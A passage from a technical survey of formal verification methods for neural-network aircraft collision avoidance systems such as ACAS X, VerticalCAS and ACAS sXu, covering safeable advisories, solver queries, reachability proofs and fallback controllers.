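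In one of these cases, the advisory causes the NMAC. The intruder is 4,000 ft away horizontally and 600 ft higher, descending at 1,500 ft/min, and the horizontal distance shrinks by 200 ft every second. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. If both continued, the ownship would be 560 ft above the intruder when they passed after 20 seconds. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship levels off after 4 seconds, having gained only 68 ft, while the intruder continues to descend. When the horizontal distance falls to 500 ft, the vertical distance is about 95 ft. The ACAS X developers had found this behaviour independently in simulations.

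### Advisories that a later one can correct

The developers did not accept most of the other failures as faults. ACAS X is designed to avoid bothering pilots, so it often begins with "clear of conflict" or a mild advisory such as "do not climb", and issues a stronger one only if the danger persists. Pilots are not meant to follow a mild advisory forever, and doing so would often lead to a collision. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore weakened the condition. They call an advisory safeable if it is safe, or if later advisories can still make it safe.

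The test for whether a climb advisory is safeable uses two extreme paths. On the lower path, the pilot climbs as slowly as the advisory permits for ε seconds, the time until the system can issue another advisory, and then makes the strongest available climb. On the upper path, the pilot spends the ε seconds climbing as fast as the model permits, typically by accelerating at g/2 up to 10,000 ft/min, and then makes the strongest available descent. The advisory is safeable if the intruder stays clear below the whole lower path or clear above the whole upper path. Two paths are enough because any other pilot who complied is higher than the lower path and climbing at least as fast, so the strongest climb works for that pilot too. The same holds for descents from the upper path.

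If an encounter starts in a state where a safeable advisory exists, a system that always gives one when it can will keep the aircraft safe. If the current advisory is safeable, no NMAC can happen in the next ε seconds, and after that either the strongest climb or the strongest descent avoids the intruder for good. That advisory is itself safeable, so the system again has at least one safeable option. Whichever safeable advisory it chooses, the next ε seconds are also safe, and the argument repeats until the aircraft have passed each other.

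Jeannin and colleagues proved mechanically that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory is safeable, which is half of this argument. They did not formally prove the other half, that a safeable advisory is always available at the next decision. Whether one is available also depends on the system's rules. For example, the simplified system described in the next part does not allow "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" to be followed by an advisory to climb at 2,500 ft/min, so the strongest advisory it can issue next is weaker than the strongest on its list.

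The condition is also conservative because it requires a single follow-up, either the climb or the descent, to work for everything the pilot may do in the meantime. A real system decides later, based on where the aircraft has gone, so it could climb from a high position and descend from a low one. The formula therefore doesn't classify some safe states as safeable.

The second, much larger comparison with the table covered all 648 billion states for which ACAS X stores scores and took about eight days on ten 48-core machines. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition while another advisory met it. The old condition gave about 15 billion counterexamples, even though Jeannin and colleagues applied it to fewer than a third of the states. The safeable condition gave between 32 million and 899 million over the whole table, depending on the assumptions about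 delay and acceleration.

The remaining counterexamples deserve more attention because no later advisory is guaranteed to fix them. In one, both aircraft are descending, 300 ft apart vertically and 1,500 ft apart horizontally, and closing at only 90 ft/s. The table advises the ownship to maintain its current descent of 2,000 ft/min. The strongest descent the system can request later is 2,500 ft/min, which is not enough of an increase to clear the intruder, and by then it is too late to reverse. An immediate "do not descend" would have been safeable.

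Jeannin and colleagues checked 648 billion states, but only as separate points, and left continuous regions to future work. Reluplex could already check such regions for a ReLU network if someone first turned the safeable condition into linear inequalities.

### From curved regions to queries

Julian, Jeannin and colleagues did this in 2019 for VerticalCAS. The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and takes four inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and τ, the time until the horizontal distance falls to 500 ft. The network scores all nine advisories, and the system chooses the permitted one with the highest score. VerticalCAS has become a common test case. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) rechecked networks of this design,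 and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still uses the system.

Jeannin's formulas contain the closing speed, which determines how long the intruder stays within 500 ft. An intruder approaching head-on at 1,000 ft/s crosses the cylinder in one second, while one at 90 ft/s takes 11 seconds. The networks receive τ but not the closing speed, so their inputs can be identical in both cases. Julian and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, a closing speed near zero, in which the intruder never leaves the cylinder's horizontal range after entering it.

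The assumption is sound but strict. In the earlier example, the ownship is sinking at 30 ft/s when it receives "climb at least 1,500 ft/min". Suppose the intruder is 130 ft below it and just entering horizontal range. A fast intruder leaves that range after one second, when the ownship has sunk 26 ft and is still 104 ft above it. A slow intruder is still in range when the ownship reaches its lowest point, only 74 ft above it. The condition marks the state as unsafe in both cases.

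For each advisory, Julian and colleagues considered only the states where it is unsafeable but another advisory is safeable. They left out states where the intruder is so close that every advisory is unsafeable, because no network could do better there. The solver then checks whether the network gives the unsafeable advisory the highest score in any of the remaining states.

The border of this region still depends on the ownship's vertical speed, which ranges from −100 to 100 ft/s. Julian and colleagues divided this range into 100 bands, each 2 ft/s wide, and computed the border for the worst speed in each band. In the example of the level aircraft, a band from −1 to 1 ft/s puts the height after 10 seconds between 208 and 214 ft, so the condition has to use 208 instead of 211. The loss is small, and narrower bands would reduce it further but require more queries. Julian and colleagues do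 not explain how they treated the intruder's vertical speed, which is also an input to the networks.

Within a band, the borders of the unsafeable region are curves in the plane of τ and relative altitude. Straight segments replace these curves. They are either chords, which connect points on the curve, or tangents, which touch it. A chord lies on the inner side of the bend and a tangent on the outer side, so one of the two always enlarges the region. Each slice of the enlarged region also has a lower and an upper limit on τ.

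The optimised VerticalCAS policy tends to advise "clear of conflict" when an NMAC has become unavoidable, since an alert would then only incur a penalty. To prevent this, the system uses the advice for τ = 6 whenever τ is below 6 seconds, so the queries for slices in that range also evaluate the network at τ = 6.

### What the 2019 check found

VerticalCAS permits 65 combinations of a previous and a new advisory. With 100 speed bands and an average of six or seven slices for each, this came to the 42,032 queries already mentioned. Reluplex returned a counterexample for 3,957 of them. (The paper gives this as 9.14% of the queries, but its own counts make it 9.41%, so two digits have probably changed places.)

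| Advisory | Required acceleration | Networks that may give it | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | none | 9 | 2,605 |
| Do not climb | g/4 | 9 | 58 |
| Do not descend | g/4 | 9 | 33 |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | g/4 | 9 | 222 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | g/4 | 9 | 118 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | g/3 | 6 | 325 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | g/3 | 6 | 185 |
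| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | g/3 | 4 | 212 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | g/3 | 4 | 199 |

Two thirds of the counterexamples concern "clear of conflict", and some of these are plainly serious. In one plot, the region where "clear of conflict" is unsafeable extends far into the region where the network gives that advice, with the intruder close in both time and altitude. Julian and colleagues suggest using such cases to correct both the network and the policy it learned from.

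The 9.41% figure is the share of slices that fail, which is different from the share of states that are dangerous. A query on a failing slice returns one state, whether the violation fills the slice or occupies only a corner of it, and a different slicing would change the figure. The returned states are also not representative of where violations lie within a slice, because Reluplex tends to return points on the border.

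The 38,075 other queries do not amount to a partial safety guarantee either, because the argument for safety needs a safeable advisory at every decision, and an aircraft can fly from a slice that passed into one that failed. Each of the nine networks had between 361 and 555 failing slices, so the check did not prove any of them safe. The check also assumed that pilots respond immediately. Julian and colleagues planned to add a delay later.

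To check whether the straight segments had caused some of the counterexamples, Julian and colleagues ran another 143,048 queries for the network whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict". They varied the length of the segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds and also placed them on the other side of the curve, where they make the unsafeable region too small. Every setting produced 1,476 counterexamples. The smaller region contains only states that are also inside the curved border, so the segments evidently did not cause the counterexamples. They think most violations occur where the border is nearly straight anyway.

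Another version of the paper, on a University of Michigan website, gives different results for the same test. There the number of counterexamples changes, falling with finer segments if the region is too large and rising if it is too small, but all the values lie between about 16,600 and 16,700, a difference of less than 1%. In both versions, the segments hardly affect the count. The test does not cover the other simplifications, such as the speed bands and the intruder that never leaves, which may well produce spurious counterexamples.

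### The switching point

Julian and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem with their own condition. Many counterexamples lie on the border between two advisories, and some would be almost impossible for any network to avoid.

A simplified case shows why. Both aircraft fly level, and the ownship can accelerate at g/3 to climb or descend at 2,500 ft/min. With five seconds left, it can end up 127 ft higher or lower. Climbing is therefore safe if the intruder is at most 27 ft above the ownship, and descending is safe if it is at most 27 ft below. Either is safe within this 54 ft range, so the network can switch from one to the other anywhere inside it. With 4.5 seconds left, the range is 13 ft. With 4.34 seconds left, it shrinks to zero, and the network must switch exactly where the two aircraft are at the same altitude, because the ownship has to descend if the intruder is slightly higher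 and climb if it is slightly lower. With even less time, there are intruder altitudes at which neither manoeuvre is safe.

The regions for "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" and "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" meet at such a point, and around it no other advisory is safeable. The network's border between climbing and descending would have to run exactly through the point. A trained network's border passes a little to one side, and the solver finds the narrow set of states in between. More training would shrink this set but hardly ever eliminate it.

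Enlarging the regions also makes them overlap near the meeting point, so some states look unsafeable for every advisory even though one advisory would still work. If the check leaves these states out, the safety argument has a gap, because an aircraft may fly into them and the network's behaviour there is unchecked. If the check includes them, every network fails, since any advisory it gives there counts as a violation. Julian and colleagues do not say which they did.

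As a remedy, they proposed a condition called safeable2, which holds in a state if at least two advisories are safeable there. The check would cover only these states, giving the network some room to switch and excluding the narrow zone where only one safeable advisory is left. In the simplified case, the network would have to choose correctly five seconds ahead when the intruder is within 27 ft of the aircraft's own altitude, where either manoeuvre is correct, but the check would require nothing of it when the intruder is 40 ft higher and only a descent helps.

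With just two manoeuvres the condition is therefore empty, and it is useful only for systems with more advisories. Even then it does not give the same guarantee. A safeable advisory ensures that at least one safeable advisory is available at the next decision, but not two, so an aircraft can pass every safeable2 check and still reach a state that the check left out. A proof would also have to show that the network behaves well in those states or that the aircraft never reaches them.

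Julian and colleagues said only that they were exploring the idea, and no one appears to have published a check based on it. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) builds the original condition into the predictor, so that an unsafeable advisory always receives the lowest score. This is stricter than necessary, since any score below the highest would keep the system from choosing that advisory, but it gives the constraint a convex form that is easier to enforce.

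## Following cells through time, 2019 to 2022

The check of safeable advisories covers every state in an unsafeable region, including states that an aircraft following the network's advice would never reach. The alternative is to start from the states where encounters begin and work out which states the advice can lead to. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced a method for doing this and demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance and on mountain car, a textbook problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Julian then described the method in more detail, using VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, a similar system that gives turn advisories.

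### One second at a time

The method divides the state space into cells and keeps a list of the cells that an encounter can reach. For VerticalCAS, the first list contains every cell with the maximum of 40 seconds left until the intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally. The program then repeats three steps, and each round stands for one second of flight:

1. For each cell on the list, a network verifier finds every advisory that the network may give somewhere in the cell.
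2. For each of these advisories, the equations of motion give a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
3. Every cell that overlaps one of these regions goes on the new list.

An intruder can also appear late, from far above or below, so the program adds the cells with the largest altitude differences to every new list. It stops and returns "unsafe" if the list includes an NMAC cell, or "safe" if the new list is the same as the old one. In principle the lists could cycle forever, but in Julian's experiments they always converged.

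Suppose a level intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, the ownship's vertical speed is between 0 and 2 ft/s, and the network's only advisory in this cell is to descend. The pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s². One second later the ownship is sinking at 10.2 to 12.2 ft/s, and the intruder is 204.1 to 216.1 ft above it. If the cell boundaries are at multiples of 10 ft and 2 ft/s, the new region overlaps four cells, so all four go on the list. The reachable states form a slanted strip across the four cells, with the same area as the original cell, but in the next round the program treats every state in the four cells as reachable.

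Such additions can only make the list too long, so a "safe" result is a proof. At the start, the aircraft's true state is in a cell on the list. If this holds at one moment, the three steps ensure it also holds one second later. So if the list never includes an NMAC cell, no flight within the assumed limits on acceleration has an NMAC at any of the checked moments. Once the list repeats, all later lists are the same, so the proof covers all future time.

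An "unsafe" result proves much less, only that a chain of cells leads to an NMAC cell. Each link of the chain may need a different starting point. If the aircraft can enter a cell only near its lower edge, but the next link starts from the upper edge, no single flight follows the whole chain. The program also assumes that any advisory the network gives somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. Unlike an SMT solver, the method returns only the chain of cells, not a state that an engineer could try out on the network.

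### Proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

The VerticalCAS networks in this study were smaller than those in the check of safeable advisories. They had five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs and only three inputs, because the intruder always flew level. Julian used 653,600 cells, with smaller ones near the ownship's altitude. The first step required 52.5 million queries, since each of the nine networks might give any of nine advisories in each cell. The queries took 5.5 CPU-hours in total, or less than half a millisecond each, compared with about 8.5 seconds each for Reluplex in the earlier check. The networks and regions were different, and Julian also used a different tool, ReluVal, which passes bounds through the network layer by layer and is fast when the region is small.

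If pilots accelerate exactly as assumed, the proof guarantees 390 ft of vertical separation when the intruder comes within horizontal range. The list of reachable cells stops changing 29 seconds later, so an intruder that stays alongside the ownship is no danger either. When Julian allowed the pilot's acceleration to differ from the assumed value by up to 2 ft/s², the guaranteed separation dropped to 215 ft. It dropped to 101 ft at 5 ft/s² and to 12 ft at 6 ft/s², where the proof failed.

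The proof also failed with a pilot delay of three seconds, even with exact accelerations. The program had to record the last three advisories for each cell, since the pilot might still be following any of them. In the encounters that failed, the network advised a descent, but the pilot was still following older advice to climb and passed above the intruder. The network then switched to a climb, and the reversals continued. Julian added a rule that keeps the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse a second time, and the proof then succeeded.

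HorizontalCAS was harder to check. Bounds on distances and angles become very loose when an aircraft turns, so Julian trained the networks to take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates. Even so, the check needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours, and it covered only one pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Assuming exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, it guaranteed a horizontal separation of 1,046 ft. A slight error in the turn rates made the proof fail. Julian then retrained the networks with a smaller penalty for alerts, so they alerted more often, and the new networks passed with an error of 0.2° per second. This tolerance is still narrow, because the model behind the original HorizontalCAS table allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1° per second.

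The proof failed again when both aircraft had the same speed. An intruder as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it, and no choice of cells will prevent this. Position errors of up to 5% made the ReluVal queries about a hundred times slower, and the result was "unsafe" because many cells then contained both "strong left" and "strong right".

These proofs cover only one moment per second. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for checking only discrete moments in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, and the same criticism applies here. This makes little difference for HorizontalCAS, because the distance between the aircraft can shrink by at most 193 ft in half a second at these speeds, so 1,046 ft at every whole second means more than 850 ft in between. But the 101 ft in the VerticalCAS result is only one foot more than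 the limit, so a brief NMAC between two checks is conceivable.

Clavière and colleagues also object to exploring the entire state space when an aircraft can reach only part of it. Julian had already found that a proof did not need to cover the whole space. One HorizontalCAS experiment started with intruders much closer than the edge of sensor range, to test how late the system could start acting. The proof failed when the starting set left out a circle corresponding to 20 seconds of straight flight, but succeeded with 24 seconds. Julian suggested using larger cells wherever the advice does not affect safety. Genin later combined reachability analysis with an algorithm that finds the states where the advice does affect safety, so the solver needs to check the controller only in those states.

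### Two checks of the ACAS sXu prototype

ACAS sXu is the version of ACAS X for small drones, which have even less storage than large unmanned aircraft. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks on the turn-advisory table of an early prototype. The networks took up 792 kB instead of the table's 2 GB and gave the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of the table's states. They then asked whether the networks also agree with the table between its points, and whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can have a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

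For the first question they used Marabou, an SMT-based successor to Reluplex. Each network had more than 810,000 training points, too many to check around each one separately, so they grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into boxes, typically about 71,000 boxes per network. They then used Marabou to search each box for a state where another advisory scores better. If it found one, they split the box into four and checked each part. They stopped splitting when each side of a part was down to 5% of the variable's full range, and counted any part that still failed as not robust.

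They left out five networks whose training data contained only "clear of conflict", and sampled about 1% of the boxes for the other 45. Of these 36,375 boxes, all but 98 finished in the first run, which used four threads and a limit of 20 minutes per box. The boxes that finished took a median of 3 seconds and a mean of 14 seconds. The other 98 needed more threads or more time, and the last three ran on 96 threads. If the average box takes 14 seconds, checking every box for all 45 networks would take about 13,000 hours on four threads, though many machines could share the work.

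The robust share of a network is the fraction of the sampled volume where Marabou proved that the network gives the expected advisory. The median over the 45 networks was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%. Four networks were below 95%, and the lowest was at 67.03%.

These percentages are hard to interpret. They are too low in one respect, because a tiny violation makes a whole part count as not robust, and even the smallest parts cover 18° of the intruder's heading. But the boxes leave out some regions, including the borders between advisories, where disagreement is most likely. Irfan and colleagues also replaced the boxes' curved edges with straight ones on the inside, so every counterexample was genuine, but thin strips along the edges went unchecked. Even a genuine counterexample shows only that the network and the table disagree, which may be harmless.

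The second check used Julian's method, again with ReluVal because it is fast on small cells. It fixed the speeds at 186 ft/s for the ownship and 142 ft/s for the intruder, one of the table's 72 speed combinations. ReluVal took about 3 hours per network on a coarse grid of 6.86 million cells, and the result was inconclusive. Irfan and colleagues then made the cells smaller in x and y, particularly near the NMAC region and on the routes to it, for a total of 34.6 million. ReluVal took only about 4 hours per network on this grid despite the fivefold increase in cells, presumably because each small cell needs less work. This time the proof succeeded and guaranteed a horizontal separation of 1,000 ft.

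They also ran the analysis on the original table, and repeated it with errors in the turn rates of both aircraft. The first two columns of results are for intruders that may start at a different altitude. In the last two, both aircraft start at the same altitude and at maximum range.

| Turn-rate error (° per second) | Network, any altitude (ft) | Table, any altitude (ft) | Network, same altitude (ft) | Table, same altitude (ft) |
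|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,600.5 | 2,756.1 |
| 0.1 | 818.9 | 410 | 2,545.3 | 1,788.9 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 279.5 | 2,438.2 | 1,777.8 |
| 0.3 | not given | not given | 992.5 | 540.8 |
| 0.4 | not given | not given | 922.0 | 485.4 |
| 0.5 | not given | not given | 820.1 | 459.6 |

The limit is 500 ft, so with intruders at any altitude, the network passes with an error of 0.1° per second but not with 0.2°. Irfan and colleagues conclude that the networks can be proved safe whenever the table can, and that replacing the table does not seem to reduce safety. However, the figures are lower bounds, and those for the table may be looser, so they do not show that the networks keep aircraft farther apart than the table does.

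Irfan and colleagues describe strong advisories as turns of 3° per second, but their flight model uses 3.5° per second, the same rate as the HorizontalCAS study. Unless this is a misprint, the proof assumes sharper turns than the advisories require.

Networks with imperfect robust shares may have passed the second check because their disagreements with the table are in states that no encounter reaches, or because a later advisory makes up for a poor one. But the first check covered the full range of speeds, while the second covered only one pair of speeds, so disagreements at other speeds could still lead to an NMAC.

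### Smaller cells where the advice changes

In these studies people chose the cell sizes by hand, but the method in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* chooses them automatically. It starts with one cell that covers the whole state space and uses ReluVal to find which advisories the network may give there. If there are several, it splits the cell and repeats the process on the parts, down to a minimum size. The cells end up large where the advice is uniform and small along the borders between advisories.

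The program avoids many ReluVal queries by first running the network at the corners of each cell. If the corners have different advisories, the program can split the cell without a query, and only in the directions in which the advisories differ. If the corners agree, ReluVal still has to check the interior, because the advisory may change and then change back inside the cell, as with the dip in the braking network. For VerticalCAS networks with four inputs, this method took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds without the corner check and an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

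The aim was to find an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC, because an answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is of little use if pilots sometimes make mistakes. In the model, the pilot responds one second late, and after any advisory other than "clear of conflict" there is a 20% chance each second that the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction. Enough wrong accelerations in a row can lead to an NMAC with any network, so Julian's method would classify them all as unsafe.

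As in the task with the pit, the calculation counts every NMAC cell as certain failure and always assumes the worst next cell. Suppose an advisory leads with probability 0.8 to a region that overlaps cells with bounds of 0.01 and 0.03, and with probability 0.2 to a region that overlaps cells with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. The bound for this advisory is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.124. If the network may give several advisories in the cell, the program takes the highest of their bounds. It repeats this for all cells until the bounds stop changing.

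In a simplified version, with the intruder always descending at 90 ft/s, using small cells only along the advisory borders gave an uninformative bound of 1. Much of the error came from regions like the second one in the example, where the possible next cells have very different bounds. The program therefore also split cells when the bounds of their possible next cells differed by more than a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 reduced the bound to 0.372, and one of 0.005 reduced it to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million.

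For the full model, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the probability of an NMAC is at most 0.0605 for an encounter starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. In the worst starting cell, both aircraft are descending fast, with the intruder about 660 ft below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473, slightly above the estimates from simulation and from the original table. These bounds depend on the accuracy of the model of pilots and intruders, and they are probabilities per encounter, not per hour of flight.

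### Searching backwards from collisions

Several studies followed the original ACAS Xu networks through time, but only in selected encounters. Clavière and colleagues analysed aircraft flying at the same altitude at 700 and 600 ft/s. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten test cases for five of the 45 networks, with some uncertainty about the starting positions, and proved all ten safe. They say the cases are not meant to cover the whole state space.

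Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover the whole state space, including ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. To make this feasible, they changed the system so that it rounds the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft before each decision, a step called quantisation. All states that round to the same values form a cell. The network receives the same input throughout a cell and so gives the same advisory, which means that running it once per cell is enough to find its advice everywhere without a solver. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* had already used this idea to check single decisions of the ACAS Xu networks.

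A proof of safety then applies to the network with rounding, which can behave quite differently from the network alone. For example, if gaps between 1 and 2 are rounded to 1.5 and gaps between 2 and 3 to 2.5, the braking network with the dip brakes with 1.5 in the first cell and 0.5 in the second, which is at least 1/x at every gap from 1 to 3. Without rounding, the network is unsafe at 1.75 and at every gap above 2.618. Rounding can also make a safe controller unsafe, if the network brakes more weakly at the rounded state than at the true one.

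Bak and Tran searched backwards from the NMACs. In their first attempt, they divided all possible NMAC states into 1,267,200 pieces according to position, heading, speeds, the last advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing. For each piece, the program computes the set of states one second earlier that lead into it under that advisory. This set is exact because, for a fixed turn rate, the motion is linear in the positions and velocities of the aircraft. The program then runs the network on each cell that the set touches and keeps only the states where the network gives that advisory. It repeats this second by second until no states are left or it reaches a state more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, where encounters begin.

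Julian's method puts a whole cell on the list if the aircraft can reach any part of it. The backward search keeps only the part of the cell that leads to the collision, so the rounded system can actually follow any path it finds. Bak and Tran replayed each path from its starting state without rounding to check whether the original system also collided. If it didn't, they halved one of the rounding steps and searched again.

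With steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, the search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the first collisions it found also happened in the original system. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the network commands a turn immediately, but the ownship is too slow to get away. In a worse case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the ownship is already moving away from its path, but the network turns it back into the intruder's way. In a third, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180° a few seconds before the collision, and the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause.

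These results assume perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. The 45 networks are the same ones that had met most of the hand-written requirements in the Reluplex study.

Random simulation can find some of these collisions. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. The simulated collisions mostly involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. The fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 964 ft/s.

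When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, the search proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million pieces. It also proved the system safe at the two fixed speeds of the HorizontalCAS study, in 61 seconds compared with 227 CPU-hours for Julian's method. Some of this difference comes from the hardware, because Bak and Tran used a machine with 128 virtual processors, so their 61-second run may have used up to about two CPU-hours. The collisions are therefore consistent with the earlier proofs, but they show how much those proofs depended on fixing the speeds.

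Bak and Tran prove that with ever finer rounding, the procedure eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded one safe, though in the second case the original may still be unsafe. They suggest that manufacturers could build the rounding into the aircraft, which would slightly reduce performance. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table, and the proof would apply to the system that actually flies, whatever the size or type of the network. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) describes how to compute exact backward sets for ReLU networks without rounding, provided the system they control is linear. This would not be enough for ACAS Xu, because its networks take distances and angles as inputs, and these are not linear functions of the aircraft's positions.

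## Checking only the states where the action matters, 2021 to 2023

In most states, a single decision makes no difference to safety. If the intruder is far away, the ownship can take any action for a second and still avoid it later. If the intruder is already too close, no action guarantees an escape. A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) set out to find the states in between, where the present action decides whether the ownship can still avoid a collision, and to check the network only there. They call these states critical. The idea came from their earlier work on a safety controller for ACAS X, which left the main controller unverified and overruled it when necessary.

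### A controller that waits until the last safe moment

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues describe a fallback controller that runs alongside a primary controller, which may be a neural network, a lookup table or a human operator. The fallback controller has a small library of plans. Formulas proved correct in advance determine whether a plan avoids a collision from a given state. The version for ACAS X has seven plans, each consisting of one or two advisories that lead to the strongest available climb or descent.

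Once a second, the fallback controller tests whether one of its plans would still work if it waited another second, whatever the primary controller did in the meantime. If so, it does not interfere. Otherwise, it checks whether the primary controller's current action is part of a plan that would work if started now. If not, it takes over and starts such a plan. Nothing needs to be proved about the primary controller, because the test covers every action it might choose.

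Kouskoulas and colleagues tested this on a 2016 version of ACAS X. They constructed encounters around critical states in which ACAS X gave an advisory that could lead to an NMAC, although a safe one existed. When sensor errors stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs, the fallback controller prevented every NMAC. They then ran 12,109 encounters with errors larger than those limits. With ACAS X alone, about 90% of these encounters led to an NMAC. The rate fell to about 45% when the fallback controller adjusted the scores ACAS X uses to choose advisories, and was lower still when the fallback controller chose the advisories itself.

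The benefit almost disappeared in ordinary encounters. Over 500,000 encounters drawn from a statistical model of US airspace, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) fell from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. Kouskoulas and colleagues conclude that such samples contain too few encounters that pass through the critical states, even though these states matter most just before a collision.

According to Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a fallback controller and the network may also interfere with each other so that the vehicle makes little progress towards its goal. For example, a drone whose route passes close to another aircraft might turn away whenever the fallback controller takes over and turn back whenever the network regains control. A network that always acted safely by itself would never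 need overruling, so APL started a project to prove the safety of the network directly.

### A game with a hostile intruder

Genin presented the resulting method at the High Confidence Software and Systems conference in 2022. The test case is a two-dimensional game, far simpler than ACAS X. The ownship starts on the left and the intruder on the right, a fixed distance apart, and they fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed. At each time step, both choose a vertical acceleration, up or down, of at most 0.2 px/s² for the ownship and 0.15 px/s² for the intruder (distances are in pixels). The intruder tries to hit the ownship, which has to avoid it while changing altitude as little as possible.

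*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* points out that earlier analyses of ACAS X severely restricted how the intruder may fly. In this game, the intruder reacts to the ownship, which makes it more dangerous. But the ownship can always accelerate 0.05 px/s² harder than the intruder, and no proof would be possible without some such advantage. Julian had found the same for HorizontalCAS when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

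The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 hard-tanh neurons and one output, the ownship's acceleration. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, which tests a network's actions in a simulator and favours those that earn a higher reward.

Genin and colleagues divide the states of the game into four classes, which they took from the work on the fallback controller:

- **Safeable:** whatever the ownship does now, it will still be able to avoid the intruder at the next time step, even if the intruder makes the worst possible moves.
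- **Critical:** the ownship will still be able to avoid the intruder at the next time step if it chooses a suitable action now.
- **Unsafe:** no action available now guarantees that the ownship can avoid the intruder, though the intruder may still miss.
- **Fail:** a collision is happening or has become unavoidable.

Here, "safeable" describes a state in which every possible action leaves a way to stay safe. In the work of Jeannin and of Julian, it describes an advisory, which is safeable in a given state if it is safe or a later advisory can make up for it. A state in which "climb" is safeable in the earlier sense and "descend" is not would be a critical state in APL's terms. Julian and colleagues were therefore already checking something close to the critical set when they left out the states where no advisory is safeable.

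An example with invented numbers illustrates the classes. Suppose the ownship decides once a second, and the aircraft collide if they are less than 10 px apart vertically when they meet. The projected separation is the vertical distance they would have at that moment if neither accelerated from now on. If the ownship accelerates away at 0.2 px/s² and the intruder follows at 0.15 px/s², the difference of 0.05 px/s² adds 0.025t² px to the separation over t seconds. With 20 seconds left, this adds 10 px, so the ownship can avoid a collision even if the projected separation is zero. With 16 seconds left, it adds only 6.4 px, so the projected separation must already be at least 3.6 px.

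| Seconds until they meet | Fail | Unsafe | Critical | Safeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or more | none | none | none | all states |
| 20 | none | none | below 7.8 px | 7.8 px or more |
| 16 | none | below 3.6 px | 3.6 to 9.8 px | 9.8 px or more |
| 10 | none | below 7.5 px | 7.5 to 11.3 px | 11.3 px or more |
| 5 | below 5.6 px | 5.6 to 9.4 px | 9.4 to 11.2 px | 11.2 px or more |

The limit for safeable states allows the ownship to accelerate fully in the wrong direction for one second while the intruder takes advantage of it. With 16 seconds left, such a mistake reduces the projected separation by 5.4 px. A separation of 9.8 px would fall to 4.4 px, which is just enough with 15 seconds left. The critical states form a thin layer around the unsafe ones, and the layer gets thinner as the aircraft approach each other.

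### From acceleration limits to queries

Genin and colleagues compute two limits on the relative vertical acceleration of the aircraft to find the critical states and the actions that are safe in them. The limits are the lowest relative acceleration with which the intruder passes safely above the ownship and the highest with which it passes safely below. Passing safely means that the aircraft stay vertically separated for as long as they overlap horizontally. A state is unsafe if the limits require more than the ownship can guarantee against the worst-case intruder.

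The limits are nonlinear, like the curve in the braking example, so the team divided the state space into cubes and replaced each limit with its strictest value in each cube. The three axes are relative altitude, relative vertical velocity and time until the horizontal conflict.

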